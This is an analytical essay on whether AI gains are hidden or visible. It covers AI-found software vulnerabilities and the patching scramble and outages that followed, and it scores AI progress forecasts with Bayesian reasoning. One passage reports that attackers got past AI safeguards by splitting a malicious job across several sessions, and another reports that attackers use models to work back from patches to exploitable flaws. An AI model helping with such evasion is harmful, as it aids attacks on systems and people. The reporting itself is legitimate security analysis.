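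On this view, a model that nobody has adopted has no impact, not even a hidden one. Suppose a model could run a hospital's pharmacy, but no hospital has connected it to patient records, tested it on real prescriptions or decided who is responsible for its mistakes. The model has not affected any patients. Connecting and testing it may also reveal that it can't do the job after all, or can do only a small and dull part of it. A high test score is then evidence about only one of the things that impact requires, and the public is right to see no change.

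Narayanan and Kapoor's later work gives poor reliability as one reason why AI's eventual impact might be smaller than its capabilities suggest. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a talk, Narayanan describes a big gap between models and products and argues that evaluating a model doesn't tell us whether a product is useful. In February 2026, he and Kapoor used their newsletter of the same name to announce a paper that measures the gap between what agents can do and what they do dependably. Even the best models showed such a gap on Google's test of easy questions.

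The other reason is that making a task cheaper may not make the whole service cheaper. Also in February, a post in the newsletter applied the framework to law and argued that AI won't automatically make legal services cheaper. For example, if AI lets both sides in a lawsuit write ten times as many documents, each side also has ten times as many to answer, and neither client saves money. Even if every law firm adopted AI, their clients might not benefit.

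The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI's effects could arrive gradually and still be different in kind from those of earlier technologies. This is a fair objection to the word "normal", but it doesn't refute the argument about speed. The pace of AI adoption challenges that argument more directly. According to daily.dev's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor respond that people get access to AI instantly but take time to integrate it into their work. The executives' answers fit this explanation well, since most firms use AI but few report any effect.

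The argument that slow adoption delays visible effects is weakest where AI can do the integration itself. An agent can rewrite a firm's software, document its procedures and test the result, whereas people had to redesign factories around electric motors. The GitHub figures give this some support. Autocomplete, which only helps people write code, raised releases by about 10%. Agents that also help with later stages added another 20%. But the last obstacle is often getting a manager's approval, a regulator's permission or a customer's trust, and faster agents don't necessarily help with that.

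Security offers some evidence both for the view that AI will have effects quickly and for the view that they will take decades. AI-discovered flaws changed the CVE list within months. But these discoveries protect users only once the fixes are installed, which depends on the ordinary process of adoption.

### How to tell a late effect from a missing one

At first, a delayed effect is hard to distinguish from no effect, but a delayed effect should grow over time. In the table, the average gain roughly doubles every year up to year 4, although the amounts are tiny. Such growth should appear among early and heavy users before it appears in national averages. British information and communications firms reported an average productivity gain of 0.8%, nearly three times the average for all firms in the four countries. If that figure is no higher in a few years, the case for a delay will be much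 weaker.

Gains should also be larger where firms have changed more. David found that the productivity surge of the 1920s was strongly associated with the switch to unit drive, which required a redesign. The same comparison is harder for AI because firms that are already more productive are more likely to adopt it, as Yotzov and colleagues found in Britain. Simply comparing users with non-users would therefore mix AI's effect with advantages those firms already had. Following the same firms before and after a redesign would be a better test.

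AI's effect on software releases has grown with each generation of tools, which suggests a delay. People's use of new apps has not grown, which could mean a longer delay or no benefit at all. If releases keep rising for several years while use stays flat, a lack of worthwhile new apps becomes a more likely explanation than a delay.

The executives' forecast of a 1.4% gain can also be checked around the end of 2028, when the forecast period ends, and the economists plan to repeat their survey twice a year. If executives still report almost no effect by then and again expect a large one within three years, their new forecast will be based on hope.

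Some forecast effects are too small to test in this way. Yotzov and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise American total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. They also cite Briggs and Kodnani's estimate that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour over a similar period. Both estimates predate the agents of 2026. An extra 1.5 points a year would be easy to see within a few years. But if Acemoglu is right, even a decade of national statistics may not be enough to distinguish the effect he predicts from no effect.

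## How the gains in security reached the public

Security specialists had good reason to expect a flood of newly found flaws by February 2026, when Anthropic announced its first 500. Some had been talking about a "Vulnpocalypse" for months before Claude Mythos Preview appeared, according to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026), which collected 25 names for the flood. Governments and large companies followed in April, when the announcement of Mythos Preview caused alarm and even panic at their highest levels, according to *Six Months After Mythos, Here's How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026). Officials met the heads of large banks that month, and in May Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to prepare for a "vulnerability patch wave".

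Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its July release and more than twice as many in October's. Most people would have noticed only another request to restart their computer. Two critical flaws in PHP, the software behind about 70% of websites, also emerged in October. A serious flaw in the programming language Java followed in November, along with a week of outages at banks, airlines and government agencies, although AI's part in the outages is uncertain.

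### From a report to a repaired computer

The PHP patches took a long time to write, as The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains.

PHP runs on web servers and limits how much memory each visitor's request can use. In one flaw, if a request reached that limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished internal data behind and later treat it as valid. An attacker who arranged this could run their own code on the server without logging in. The other flaw arose when a fatal error left PHP pointing to memory that had belonged to an earlier request.

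A PHP developer found the first signs of the memory-limit problem in 2024, while fixing something else. Nobody had a working attack yet, and every proposed fix had a drawback, such as forcing changes to the many third-party extensions. The security team decided by consensus and struggled to choose a fix, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls this delay a "structural failure".

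On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security company Calif reported that attackers could use the problem to take over a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day. According to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026), Calif had developed working exploits with some help from AI. A person had noticed the main flaw two years earlier, although news stories often describe these flaws as discovered by AI. AI helped show that the main flaw was dangerous, which finally made the repair urgent. PHP released the patches on 21 October, 71 days after the August reports.

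Between the start of July and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 CVEs. It also handled over 100 reports of flaws that weren't real, that someone had already reported, or that the team couldn't reproduce. AI helps the team check and group reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch.

Installing a patch can take as long as writing it. Alspach notes that many companies need weeks or months to install one. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that on the day of the PHP release, server operators had to work out whether they used PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell whether it had installed. At the end of October, Whittaker wrote that millions of websites and servers were still unpatched.

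On 17 November, Calif announced that it had used AI to find the flaw in Java, which most of the largest American companies use. Oracle, which owns Java, released an update, and US officials urged organisations to install it. Two days later, PHP patched seven more critical flaws, one of which resulted from an incomplete repair in October (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). An organisation that used both PHP and Java therefore had three emergency updates to install within 30 days, in addition to Microsoft's.

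Large companies can pay for extra help. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws Mythos had found, according to Hendrix and Faler. Volunteer projects can't, and about 88% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers by 2 November still had no patch. The backlog also causes trouble with insurers, which often ask how quickly a customer patches critical flaws. Microsoft's October release alone contained 85 critical flaws, so a promise to patch every one within a fixed time is hard to keep, as Hinton (2026) points out in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*.

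Organisations that can't patch everything have to choose which flaws to fix first. Jason Lewkowicz of the consulting company Accenture told Alspach that about 80% of his early conversations with clients were about patching faster, but about 80% are now about rethinking their approach. A moderate flaw on a machine that anyone can reach over the internet may deserve attention before a severe one behind a firewall. But AI is good at *chaining*, or combining several flaws into one attack, so leaving many minor flaws unrepaired is riskier than it used to be.

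### How a patch helps attackers

Publishing a patch also helps attackers find the flaw it fixes. Suppose a program copies a visitor's name into a space meant for 64 letters without checking the name's length, and a new version adds the check. Anyone who compares the two versions can find the added line and infer that a longer name will break the old version. They can then send long names to every machine still running it.

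This comparison used to take an expert a long time, especially when the maker kept the source code private. In November, Google reported that attackers were using language models and agents to work backwards from patches to the flaws they fix (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*).

Attackers now respond to published flaws much faster than most owners do. The security company Rapid7 found that attackers began using serious flaws an average of three days after publication, and that 71% of the exploitation it tracked started within a week (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). These figures cover only flaws that attackers used, 43 of them in the third quarter. They probably slightly overstate attackers' speed, because a quarterly count misses attacks that have not happened yet.

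Even much faster patching would leave most machines exposed if attacks begin three days after a patch is released. Suppose half of the remaining vulnerable machines get the patch every 30 days. On day three, 0.5^(3/30), or about 93%, are still exposed. If half get it every 15 days instead, about 87% are still exposed on day three. The faster pace makes a much bigger difference over the following weeks.

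PHP responded by giving large web hosting companies the patches before publishing them. This mostly worked, but on 20 October, two days before the planned release, the flaws' CVE numbers began circulating online, and PHP published the patches the next day. Amazon had already recorded an attempted attack on 17 October. Whittaker suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. Attempted attacks became widespread shortly after the patches came out, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026).

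Some researchers now publish flaws at once instead of giving the maker the customary 90 days to fix them. They argue that if one AI can find a flaw, any AI can, so secrecy protects nobody. The two identical reports about PHP on 11 August support their claim that any AI can find what another has found. But the PHP case is also evidence that secrecy can help, because attackers made little known use of the flaws during the ten weeks they were kept secret, and the hosting companies got time to prepare.

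### Whether attacks rose as fast as discoveries

The US government's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue is a public list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse*, a post for Cisco's Talos group (Rosendahl, 2026), reports that by the end of September, published CVEs were up 105% on the previous year, while additions to the KEV catalogue were up 37%. KEV additions had already risen 30% the year before, so their growth had barely sped up. If the newly found flaws were all going straight into attacks, KEV additions should have risen about as fast as published CVEs.

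Other counts suggest a bigger increase. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. The monthly rate rose about 67%, from 10.6 to 17.6. VulnCheck says that attackers exploit a stable share of flaws, about 1.4%. If that share stayed the same while the CVE list doubled, the number of exploited flaws also doubled.

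These three organisations evidently count different things. If 1.4% of 100,000 flaws were exploited, that would be about 1,400, ten times Google's number, so VulnCheck must be counting much more broadly. They also cover different periods, and the KEV catalogue includes old flaws that attackers have only recently used or that officials have only recently confirmed. A third of the entries Rosendahl examined dated from 2025 or earlier.

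All such counts also lag behind the attacks, because someone has to notice an attack, investigate it and work out which flaw the attacker used. Hinton notes that the government adds a flaw to the catalogue only once it has evidence of exploitation, so flaws published this autumn may join the list later. By Talos's October count, attackers had used three of the 975 flaws in Microsoft's September release and one of the 1,415 in October's, but because of this delay it is too early for those low numbers to be very reassuring.

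Delay probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If attackers were finding many more flaws before anyone else did, a larger share of the year's new flaws should have entered the catalogue on the day they became public. That share was 29%, only about two percentage points higher than in 2025. Talos's explanation is that attackers need only enough working flaws to reach their targets and can use the same ones against many victims.

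That also limits how well these counts measure harm. The two PHP flaws would add two entries to a list of exploited flaws whether attackers took over ten servers or ten million.

Rapid7 looked more directly at attackers' use of AI and found that AI played an operational part in 8% of the threat reports it tracked. In the documented cases, people still chose the targets and aims, while AI helped make tactical decisions and carry out the attacks. Some attackers tried to avoid safeguards by splitting a malicious job across several AI sessions, so that each session contained only a harmless piece. Christiaan Beek, who leads Rapid7's intelligence work, said that the explosion in discovery was real but that a matching one in exploitation "hasn't materialized".

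The 8% is a share of reports, not of attacks, and one report can describe a single break-in or a campaign against hundreds of companies. It may be too low, because an investigator who finds an exploit on a server often can't tell whether its author used a model. In November the FBI also warned that attackers had used an AI platform called ARTEX to automate several stages of their attacks, according to The Washington Post's *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (2026). Still, Beek's comparison seems right, because the Talos and Google figures show that attacks have increased much less than discoveries.

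### The outages of November

Between 11 and 17 November, failures at well-known organisations followed one another so quickly that many people suspected a single cause. Grantham-Philips and colleagues, The Washington Post and ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) reported these explanations:

| Date | Organisation | Official explanation |
|---|---|---|
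| 11 November | Microsoft | A server upgrade, and a hidden defect in a network fix begun in the summer |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | New fibre-optic cables flooded an older system with data |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 16 November | United Airlines | An unspecified technical issue |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency | Maintenance, later linked to the PHP patches |

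The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the failures were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Officials have publicly linked only the National Security Agency's outage to AI-assisted bug finding. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after the patching that followed October's PHP alert.

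Rushed fixes for AI-found flaws may be linked to outages more widely, but the evidence is weaker. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that three unnamed people told The Washington Sun that bank executives and the NSA had privately blamed the outages on rushed patches for flaws found by AI. Stanciuc's outlet had not verified the story. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, also thought the evidence pointed towards efforts to secure systems. But Microsoft said that AI and agents had not caused its outage, and it didn't explain what its summer network fix was for. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, told ABC News that nobody had fully explained anything.

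The idea is plausible because every patch changes software that other software depends on, and a restart can expose a fault that has been there for months. Suppose each patch has a one in a thousand chance of causing a serious failure. An organisation that installs 100 patches in a month then has a roughly 10% chance of at least one such failure (1 − 0.999^100). With 1,400 patches, the chance is about 75%. The real risk depends on which patches an organisation needs and how well it tests them, but an organisation rushing to install more patches has less time to test each one.

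The outage that disrupted the most travel began when new equipment overwhelmed an older system while the aviation agency was replacing old copper wire at a site in Arkansas. All departures in the United States stopped for more than four hours, the longest such halt in 25 years, and airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights between Friday and Sunday. Nothing in the official account connects the outage with AI or a security patch.

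Official statements did not make this easy for the public to follow. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, said on television that his experts considered the events unrelated, then added that a technical adviser he couldn't name believed AI was responsible. A week later, news broke that someone had breached an unclassified CIA system. This was a real cyberattack, but it was not clear who had done it, and the reports did not connect it with AI or the outages.

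### How hidden the gains were

Unlike an unreleased model, the security gains were never secret. Anyone could read about the first 500 flaws in February, and The Wall Street Journal was warning its readers of "Bugmageddon" by 13 April. People who followed the news closely were perhaps two months behind the specialists. For everyone else, the first sign that seemed to concern them was probably the PHP scramble in October, about eight months after Anthropic's announcement. Many won't have noticed even that, because their web host did the work.

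Personal experience was also a poor guide to what AI had done. A traveller who slept in an airport on 13 November might reasonably have blamed AI, as commentators did, but officials attributed the disruption to a cable replacement. The outage that officials did trace to the new patches took down a classified network that almost nobody outside the government could have seen. This evidence suggests that AI's effects on security were hard to notice in daily life, though much easier to learn about from newspapers.

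Success is even harder to see. Whittaker had expected a wave of mass hacking after the PHP release, but it didn't come. Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network linked to the US government. Those are few known victims for software that runs on most of the web.

Whittaker gives some of the credit to the careful disclosure and some to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Some break-ins may also have gone unnoticed so far. Nobody can observe what would have happened in October without the early patches, or measure how much each of these factors mattered, so even specialists can't say how many attacks AI helped prevent.

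Companies such as Amazon can see a little more of the effect of security fixes than the public can. An attack on a patched server fails, but it may leave an entry in the server's logs, which these companies search for patterns. If someone repairs a flaw before any attacker learns of it, there is no attack to record. Users therefore can't tell a program whose maintainers quietly fixed a hundred such flaws from one that nobody ever tried to attack.

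## What forecasters can infer from hidden and visible signs

A forecaster in late 2026 might notice that chatbots look much as they did a year earlier, while the list of known software flaws has doubled. The first sign suggests slow AI progress and the second suggests fast progress. *Bayes' rule* is a formula for combining them:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the sign if progress is fast ÷ chance of the sign if progress is slow)

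The part in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose the forecaster starts at even odds, a 50% probability that progress is fast. They give unchanged consumer products a probability of 0.7 if progress is fast, because people adopt new tools slowly, and 0.95 if it is slow. Seeing unchanged products then lowers the odds from 1 to 0.7 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.74, which is a probability of 42%. The drop is small because unchanged products were likely either way.

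The forecaster also thinks a doubling of disclosed flaws has a probability of 0.6 under fast progress and 0.1 under slow progress. That likelihood ratio of 6 raises the odds of fast progress to about 4.4 to 1, or 82%. But disclosures could also double because more people looked for flaws. If this raises the probability under slow progress to 0.3, the ratio is only 2 and the probability of fast progress is 60%.

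All these inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real values. But 0.3 is plausible, because FIRST's forecasting model had to account for a lasting change in publication patterns in 2017 and 2018, long before AI was finding many flaws.

Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the signs are independent within each scenario, so that unchanged products make a doubling neither more nor less likely. That assumption could easily be wrong, since a company that moved its best engineers from chatbots to security would help produce both signs. Without it, the same four probabilities are consistent with any answer from 50% to 71%. Counting one sign several times is a worse mistake. Three websites that track the same CVE list provide one piece of evidence, but a forecaster who applied the ratio of 2 for each of them would get 85% instead of 60%.

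### What makes a good early sign

A good sign is much more likely under fast progress than under slow progress. It doesn't have to be likely under either. A sign with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.03 has a ratio of 10, so it is better evidence than the doubling of flaws, though it will appear less often. Four properties help:

- Outsiders check the results, so a company's errors or exaggerations are less likely to produce the sign.
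- The sign needs little adoption, so it can appear soon after capability improves.
- Its definition stays the same from year to year.
- People can't move it much just by trying harder or spending more.

AI capability is hard to define consistently when models change a lot. For a survey on the acceleration of AI research, METR (2025) had to decide when two models built by different methods have "the same performance". Earlier researchers had used how well a model predicts text, but that measure misses the gains from reasoning models. METR instead based its definition on how an imagined panel of experts would judge each model's economic value. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wanted to predict when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones, but couldn't tell what time horizon that would require, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

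The table shows how five possible signs do on the four tests.

| Sign | Outsiders check it | Needs little adoption | Stable definition | Hard to move by effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE counts | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Confirmed flaws in heavily reviewed code | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly |
| Solved mathematical problems | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly |
| Software releases | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
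| Consumer ratings | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |

CVE counts are a poor measure of AI progress because organisations number flaws differently and a bigger search finds more flaws even if the tools are no better. Confirmed flaws in programs such as OpenBSD or Firefox are better evidence. Skilled people had already searched that code for years, so a little more of the same effort is unlikely to explain a sudden batch of serious finds. Higher spending can still explain part of the increase, so confirmed flaws per thousand dollars would be a better measure than a plain count. A rise is more informative than a fall, because even an excellent tool finds fewer flaws once the old ones have been fixed.

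A famous mathematical problem has had the same wording for decades, and a proof checker can verify the answer. "Progress" on a problem is a looser standard, and a model that tries thousands of problems will solve more of them than a model that tries ten. Anyone can count software releases, but developers have to adopt AI before the count rises, and they choose what to release.

In a blind comparison, consumers can rate a new model the day it comes out. But their votes rank models against one another, so a rating of 1,500 may not mean the same thing in different years. A company can also train a model to sound agreeable. The four tests don't cover the ceiling effect, which may be the most serious problem with consumer ratings.

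### How the early claims turned out

Lovely was right in January 2025 that AI was still improving at technical work while headlines suggested a slowdown. He cited a METR experiment in which agents beat human experts over two hours of work but lost to the median engineer over longer periods. By late 2026, the best agents could finish some week-long software tasks. He gave no figures or dates for future progress, so only the general direction of his forecast can be checked. He also warned that the public and policymakers might ignore progress they couldn't see. Polls suggest that most of the public did not ignore it, and officials met bank executives within weeks after Mythos Preview was announced.

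Clark predicted that by summer 2026 people working with advanced AI would feel they lived in a "parallel world", but nobody can score this without a survey of how those people felt. In October he told an audience at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok that the "singularity", a period of extremely rapid AI-driven change, had begun. He acknowledges in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026) that he both narrates AI progress and helps cause it, so his impression is weak evidence that his prediction came true. His forecast that rivals would soon match Mythos Preview held up better, since OpenAI had a comparable model by May. He expected open Chinese models to match it by about October 2027.

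Ptacek made the most specific claims. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, published in March 2026, he forecast that agents would transform exploit development "within the next few months" and that the improvement would be sudden. Both predictions were largely right, since Mythos Preview appeared about a week later and was a clear jump over earlier models. He also thought that most high-impact research might soon consist of pointing an agent at source code and asking for flaws, but nobody can check this without knowing how researchers found their flaws.

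Ptacek deserves credit for reading the signs correctly, but he had already spoken to Carlini about the 500 flaws Anthropic had found, and Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview internally since 24 February, according to the AI Futures Project. One of his harder forecasts was that open Chinese models would have the same security capabilities in nine months, which means December 2026. The AI Futures Project estimated in August that Chinese models trailed by about seven months, which makes his forecast plausible, but the estimate used a composite of many benchmarks, not a test of hacking.

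### Forecasts with numbers

At the end of 2024, 421 people forecast AI progress for 2025 in a survey later analysed by Epoch AI. The results can be scored:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, problems from hacking contests | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 88% | 81% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 41% |
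| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Forecasters' largest error on any benchmark was underestimating AI's progress in hacking, and public concern grew less than they expected. Both results fit the claim that AI gains appear first in hidden domains. But AI also beat the forecast on OSWorld, which includes everyday tasks such as adding page numbers to a document, and fell short of it on software repair. The forecasters were not typical. Most came from a newsletter and social media audience, and half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. Yet they underestimated AI revenue by almost half, so paying customers were finding more use for AI than these enthusiasts had expected.

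*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario written around the time of the survey, predicted that in mid-2025 personal assistants would "struggle to get widespread usage" while specialised coding and research agents began to transform their professions "out of public focus". This forecast put a date on the claim that AI gains appear first in hidden domains. Grading their own work in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged the first part correct and the second fairly accurate. For the second, they cited Anthropic's coding agent, whose annualised revenue had passed $500 million by September 2025. That revenue is evidence of heavy use, but it doesn't show that a profession had changed.

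They also graded their numerical predictions and reported the misses. Software-repair scores reached 74.5% by mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%. Overall, they estimated that quantitative progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and the AI Futures Project raised that estimate to between 70 and 90% in August 2026. The scenario's largest numerical error was in public attention to AI, which grew much less than predicted. The group wondered whether it should have chosen a different measure. The survey question may well have been a poor measure, but forecasters who replace a measure after a miss should still count the miss.

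In the supplement *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected the best AI to score 80% on Cybench by December 2025, very close to the published 82%. The two figures are not fully comparable. Dean's forecast was for the best model inside any leading company, allowed ten tries per problem, and required the AI to cost no more than human experts, while the survey used public results and a different setup.

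Dean also forecast a "hacking horizon" of five hours by December 2026, meaning that AI would succeed at half the tasks that take a top team of five people five hours, or up to 25 person-hours. The closest evidence is the AI Security Institute's 32-step attack, which would take one person an estimated 20 hours. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. Dean's forecast looks about right, or even a little slow, but a single simulated network without defenders is weak evidence. The comparison is also inexact because five people rarely finish a job in exactly a fifth of the time one person would take.

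### The November 2026 update

On 10 November the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts of when AI will automate AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. The one who expected the fastest progress had previously given even odds of this happening before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

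Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on METR's study of Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was below 4%. Either the model was wrong or the new estimate is too high. If a study like METR's would report such a speed-up 80% of the time when it was real and 10% of the time when it wasn't, the report would raise a 4% probability to only 25%. A forecaster who already distrusted the model would start above 4% and end above 25%, and Lifland and colleagues do think their model was wrong.

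They also used several other methods, most of which pointed to late 2027 or 2028. These methods are not fully independent. One extends Anthropic's published graph of how much of its research AI does, and another relies on people's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers METR's finding consistent with what Anthropic and OpenAI have said. But METR's data came largely from Anthropic, so Anthropic's agreement is little additional evidence.

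The group has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. When it published its scenario, the group considered 2027 the single most likely year, though its median forecasts were later. Kokotajlo's median for automated programming had moved to late 2029 before AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it up to mid-2028. Forecasters should revise on new evidence, but revisions make their record harder to judge unless every version is scored. The 2027 forecasts can't be scored until that year is over.

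Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defined the term precisely enough to test the prediction. The post put the chance of it coming true at about 6%. It credited Anthropic for making a prediction at all, but said it would have been better if the company had also predicted what should happen along the way.

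### When "hidden" explains everything

A person who believes that AI gains are hidden has good reason not to expect much change in consumer products. In the opening example, unchanged products therefore have a probability of 0.7 under fast progress. If that probability were 0.2, seeing unchanged products would reduce the probability of fast progress from 50% to 17%.

But hidden gains can only weaken unchanged consumer products as evidence against fast progress, not make them evidence for it. If the gains were completely hidden, unchanged products would be equally likely under fast and slow progress, so a forecaster who started at 50% would stay there. For unchanged products to raise the probability of fast progress, improved products would have to lower it, and few people would treat a much better personal assistant as evidence of slow progress. Anyone who thinks consumer products provide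 no evidence about AI progress also can't cite Muse's 10 million sign-ups as evidence that it is fast.

Slow adoption should also become a less convincing explanation for unchanged products over time. If a forecaster sees unchanged products five years running and applies the ratio of 0.7 to 0.95 each time, the probability of fast progress falls from 50% to 18%. It should probably fall further, because 0.7 is too high by the fifth year, when adoption has had more time to happen. The years aren't independent, though, since the same slow-moving hospital or bank may explain the lack of change in all five.

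Someone who claims that consumer gains are merely delayed can make the claim testable by naming a sign and a deadline in advance. For example, they could predict that ordinary users in a blind test will prefer the 2028 version of a personal assistant to the 2026 version at least 80% of the time on tasks chosen beforehand. If users prefer it less often than that, the claim has failed the test.

### A materials study that nobody could check

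In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a paper about an AI tool at an unnamed American company with more than 1,000 researchers. Besides the gains in new materials and patents that Lovely cited, he claimed a 17% increase in product innovations, according to The Decoder. The paper received wide coverage, including in Nature. It appeared to show a large effect of AI in a field few people follow, as the hidden-domain claim predicted.

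The paper had not passed review at any journal. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two prominent MIT economists thanked in a footnote, came to doubt it and took their concerns to the university. In *Assuring an accurate research record* (May 2025), MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT asked for the paper's withdrawal but did not disclose the findings of its confidential review. Lovely's TIME article now carries a note about the removed reference dated 12 November, so the claim stayed in the article for at least five months after MIT disowned the paper.

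Readers of Toner-Rodgers's paper could not visit the company or examine its records. By contrast, when Anthropic reports a flaw in OpenBSD, the maintainers can run the input and see whether the system crashes. Suppose a genuine finding like Toner-Rodgers's has a probability of 0.5 if progress is fast and 0.05 if it is slow, a ratio of 10. If there is also a 20% chance that, without a genuine finding, a similar paper would appear through error or invention, the probabilities of seeing such a paper become 0.6 and 0.24, and the ratio falls to 2.5. Readers could have made that allowance before anyone suspected this particular paper.

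Once MIT disowned the data, the right response for forecasters was to return to the odds they would have given without the paper. The paper's failure is not evidence that AI doesn't help materials scientists. Its influence is harder to undo, because other people may have built on it. Acemoglu and Autor said they spoke out because the paper was still affecting projections about AI and science.

### Results that companies choose to publish

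Even accurate results can mislead when a company publishes only some of them. Suppose a new model is no better than the old one, but on any one test it has a 5% chance of looking much better by luck. If the company runs 20 independent tests, the chance that the new model looks much better on at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. A reader who sees only that result can't judge it without knowing how many tests the company ran. OpenAI's mathematics results from October are easier to interpret because the number of problems attempted, about 4,000, is public.

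AI companies may have reasons not to report strong results. Some forecasters in the 2024 survey underestimated Cybench scores partly because they expected companies to avoid reporting strong hacking results, which might bring unwelcome scrutiny. Safety rules can create the same incentive. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider who automatically assumes that companies exaggerate could therefore adjust in the wrong direction.

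Independent access helps, but it has limits. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models for the work. METR could also disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence. Publishing the redacted material might not have settled much. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it.

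### From one domain to another

A flood of confirmed flaws is mainly evidence that AI has become better at finding flaws, though the example at the start treated "AI progress" as a single thing. Suppose a forecaster thinks fast progress in everyday advice has a 50% chance if progress in security is fast, and 30% if it isn't. Raising their confidence in fast security progress from 50% to 82% raises their estimate for advice only from 40% to 46%.

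The carry-over might be stronger than that. Epoch AI observes that models' scores on hard mathematics and simple computer tasks correlate closely with their scores on programming and hacking, perhaps because all of them reflect a common ability. But a model can improve at everything and still improve far more at some tasks than at others. The benchmarks are also alike in that a computer can mark the answers.

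A model's abilities can differ widely between domains. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is skilled at long software tasks, but it scored 53.6% on Humanity's Sixth Sense, compared with 93.1% for people (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 476*). The test covers what pictures and videos imply but don't show directly, such as whether a bookcase has room for more books. Clark is more impressed by how well a general-purpose model does at tasks that many people thought would need a different kind of AI than by the gap. A forecaster interested in household robots would learn more from repeating that test each year than from watching the CVE list.
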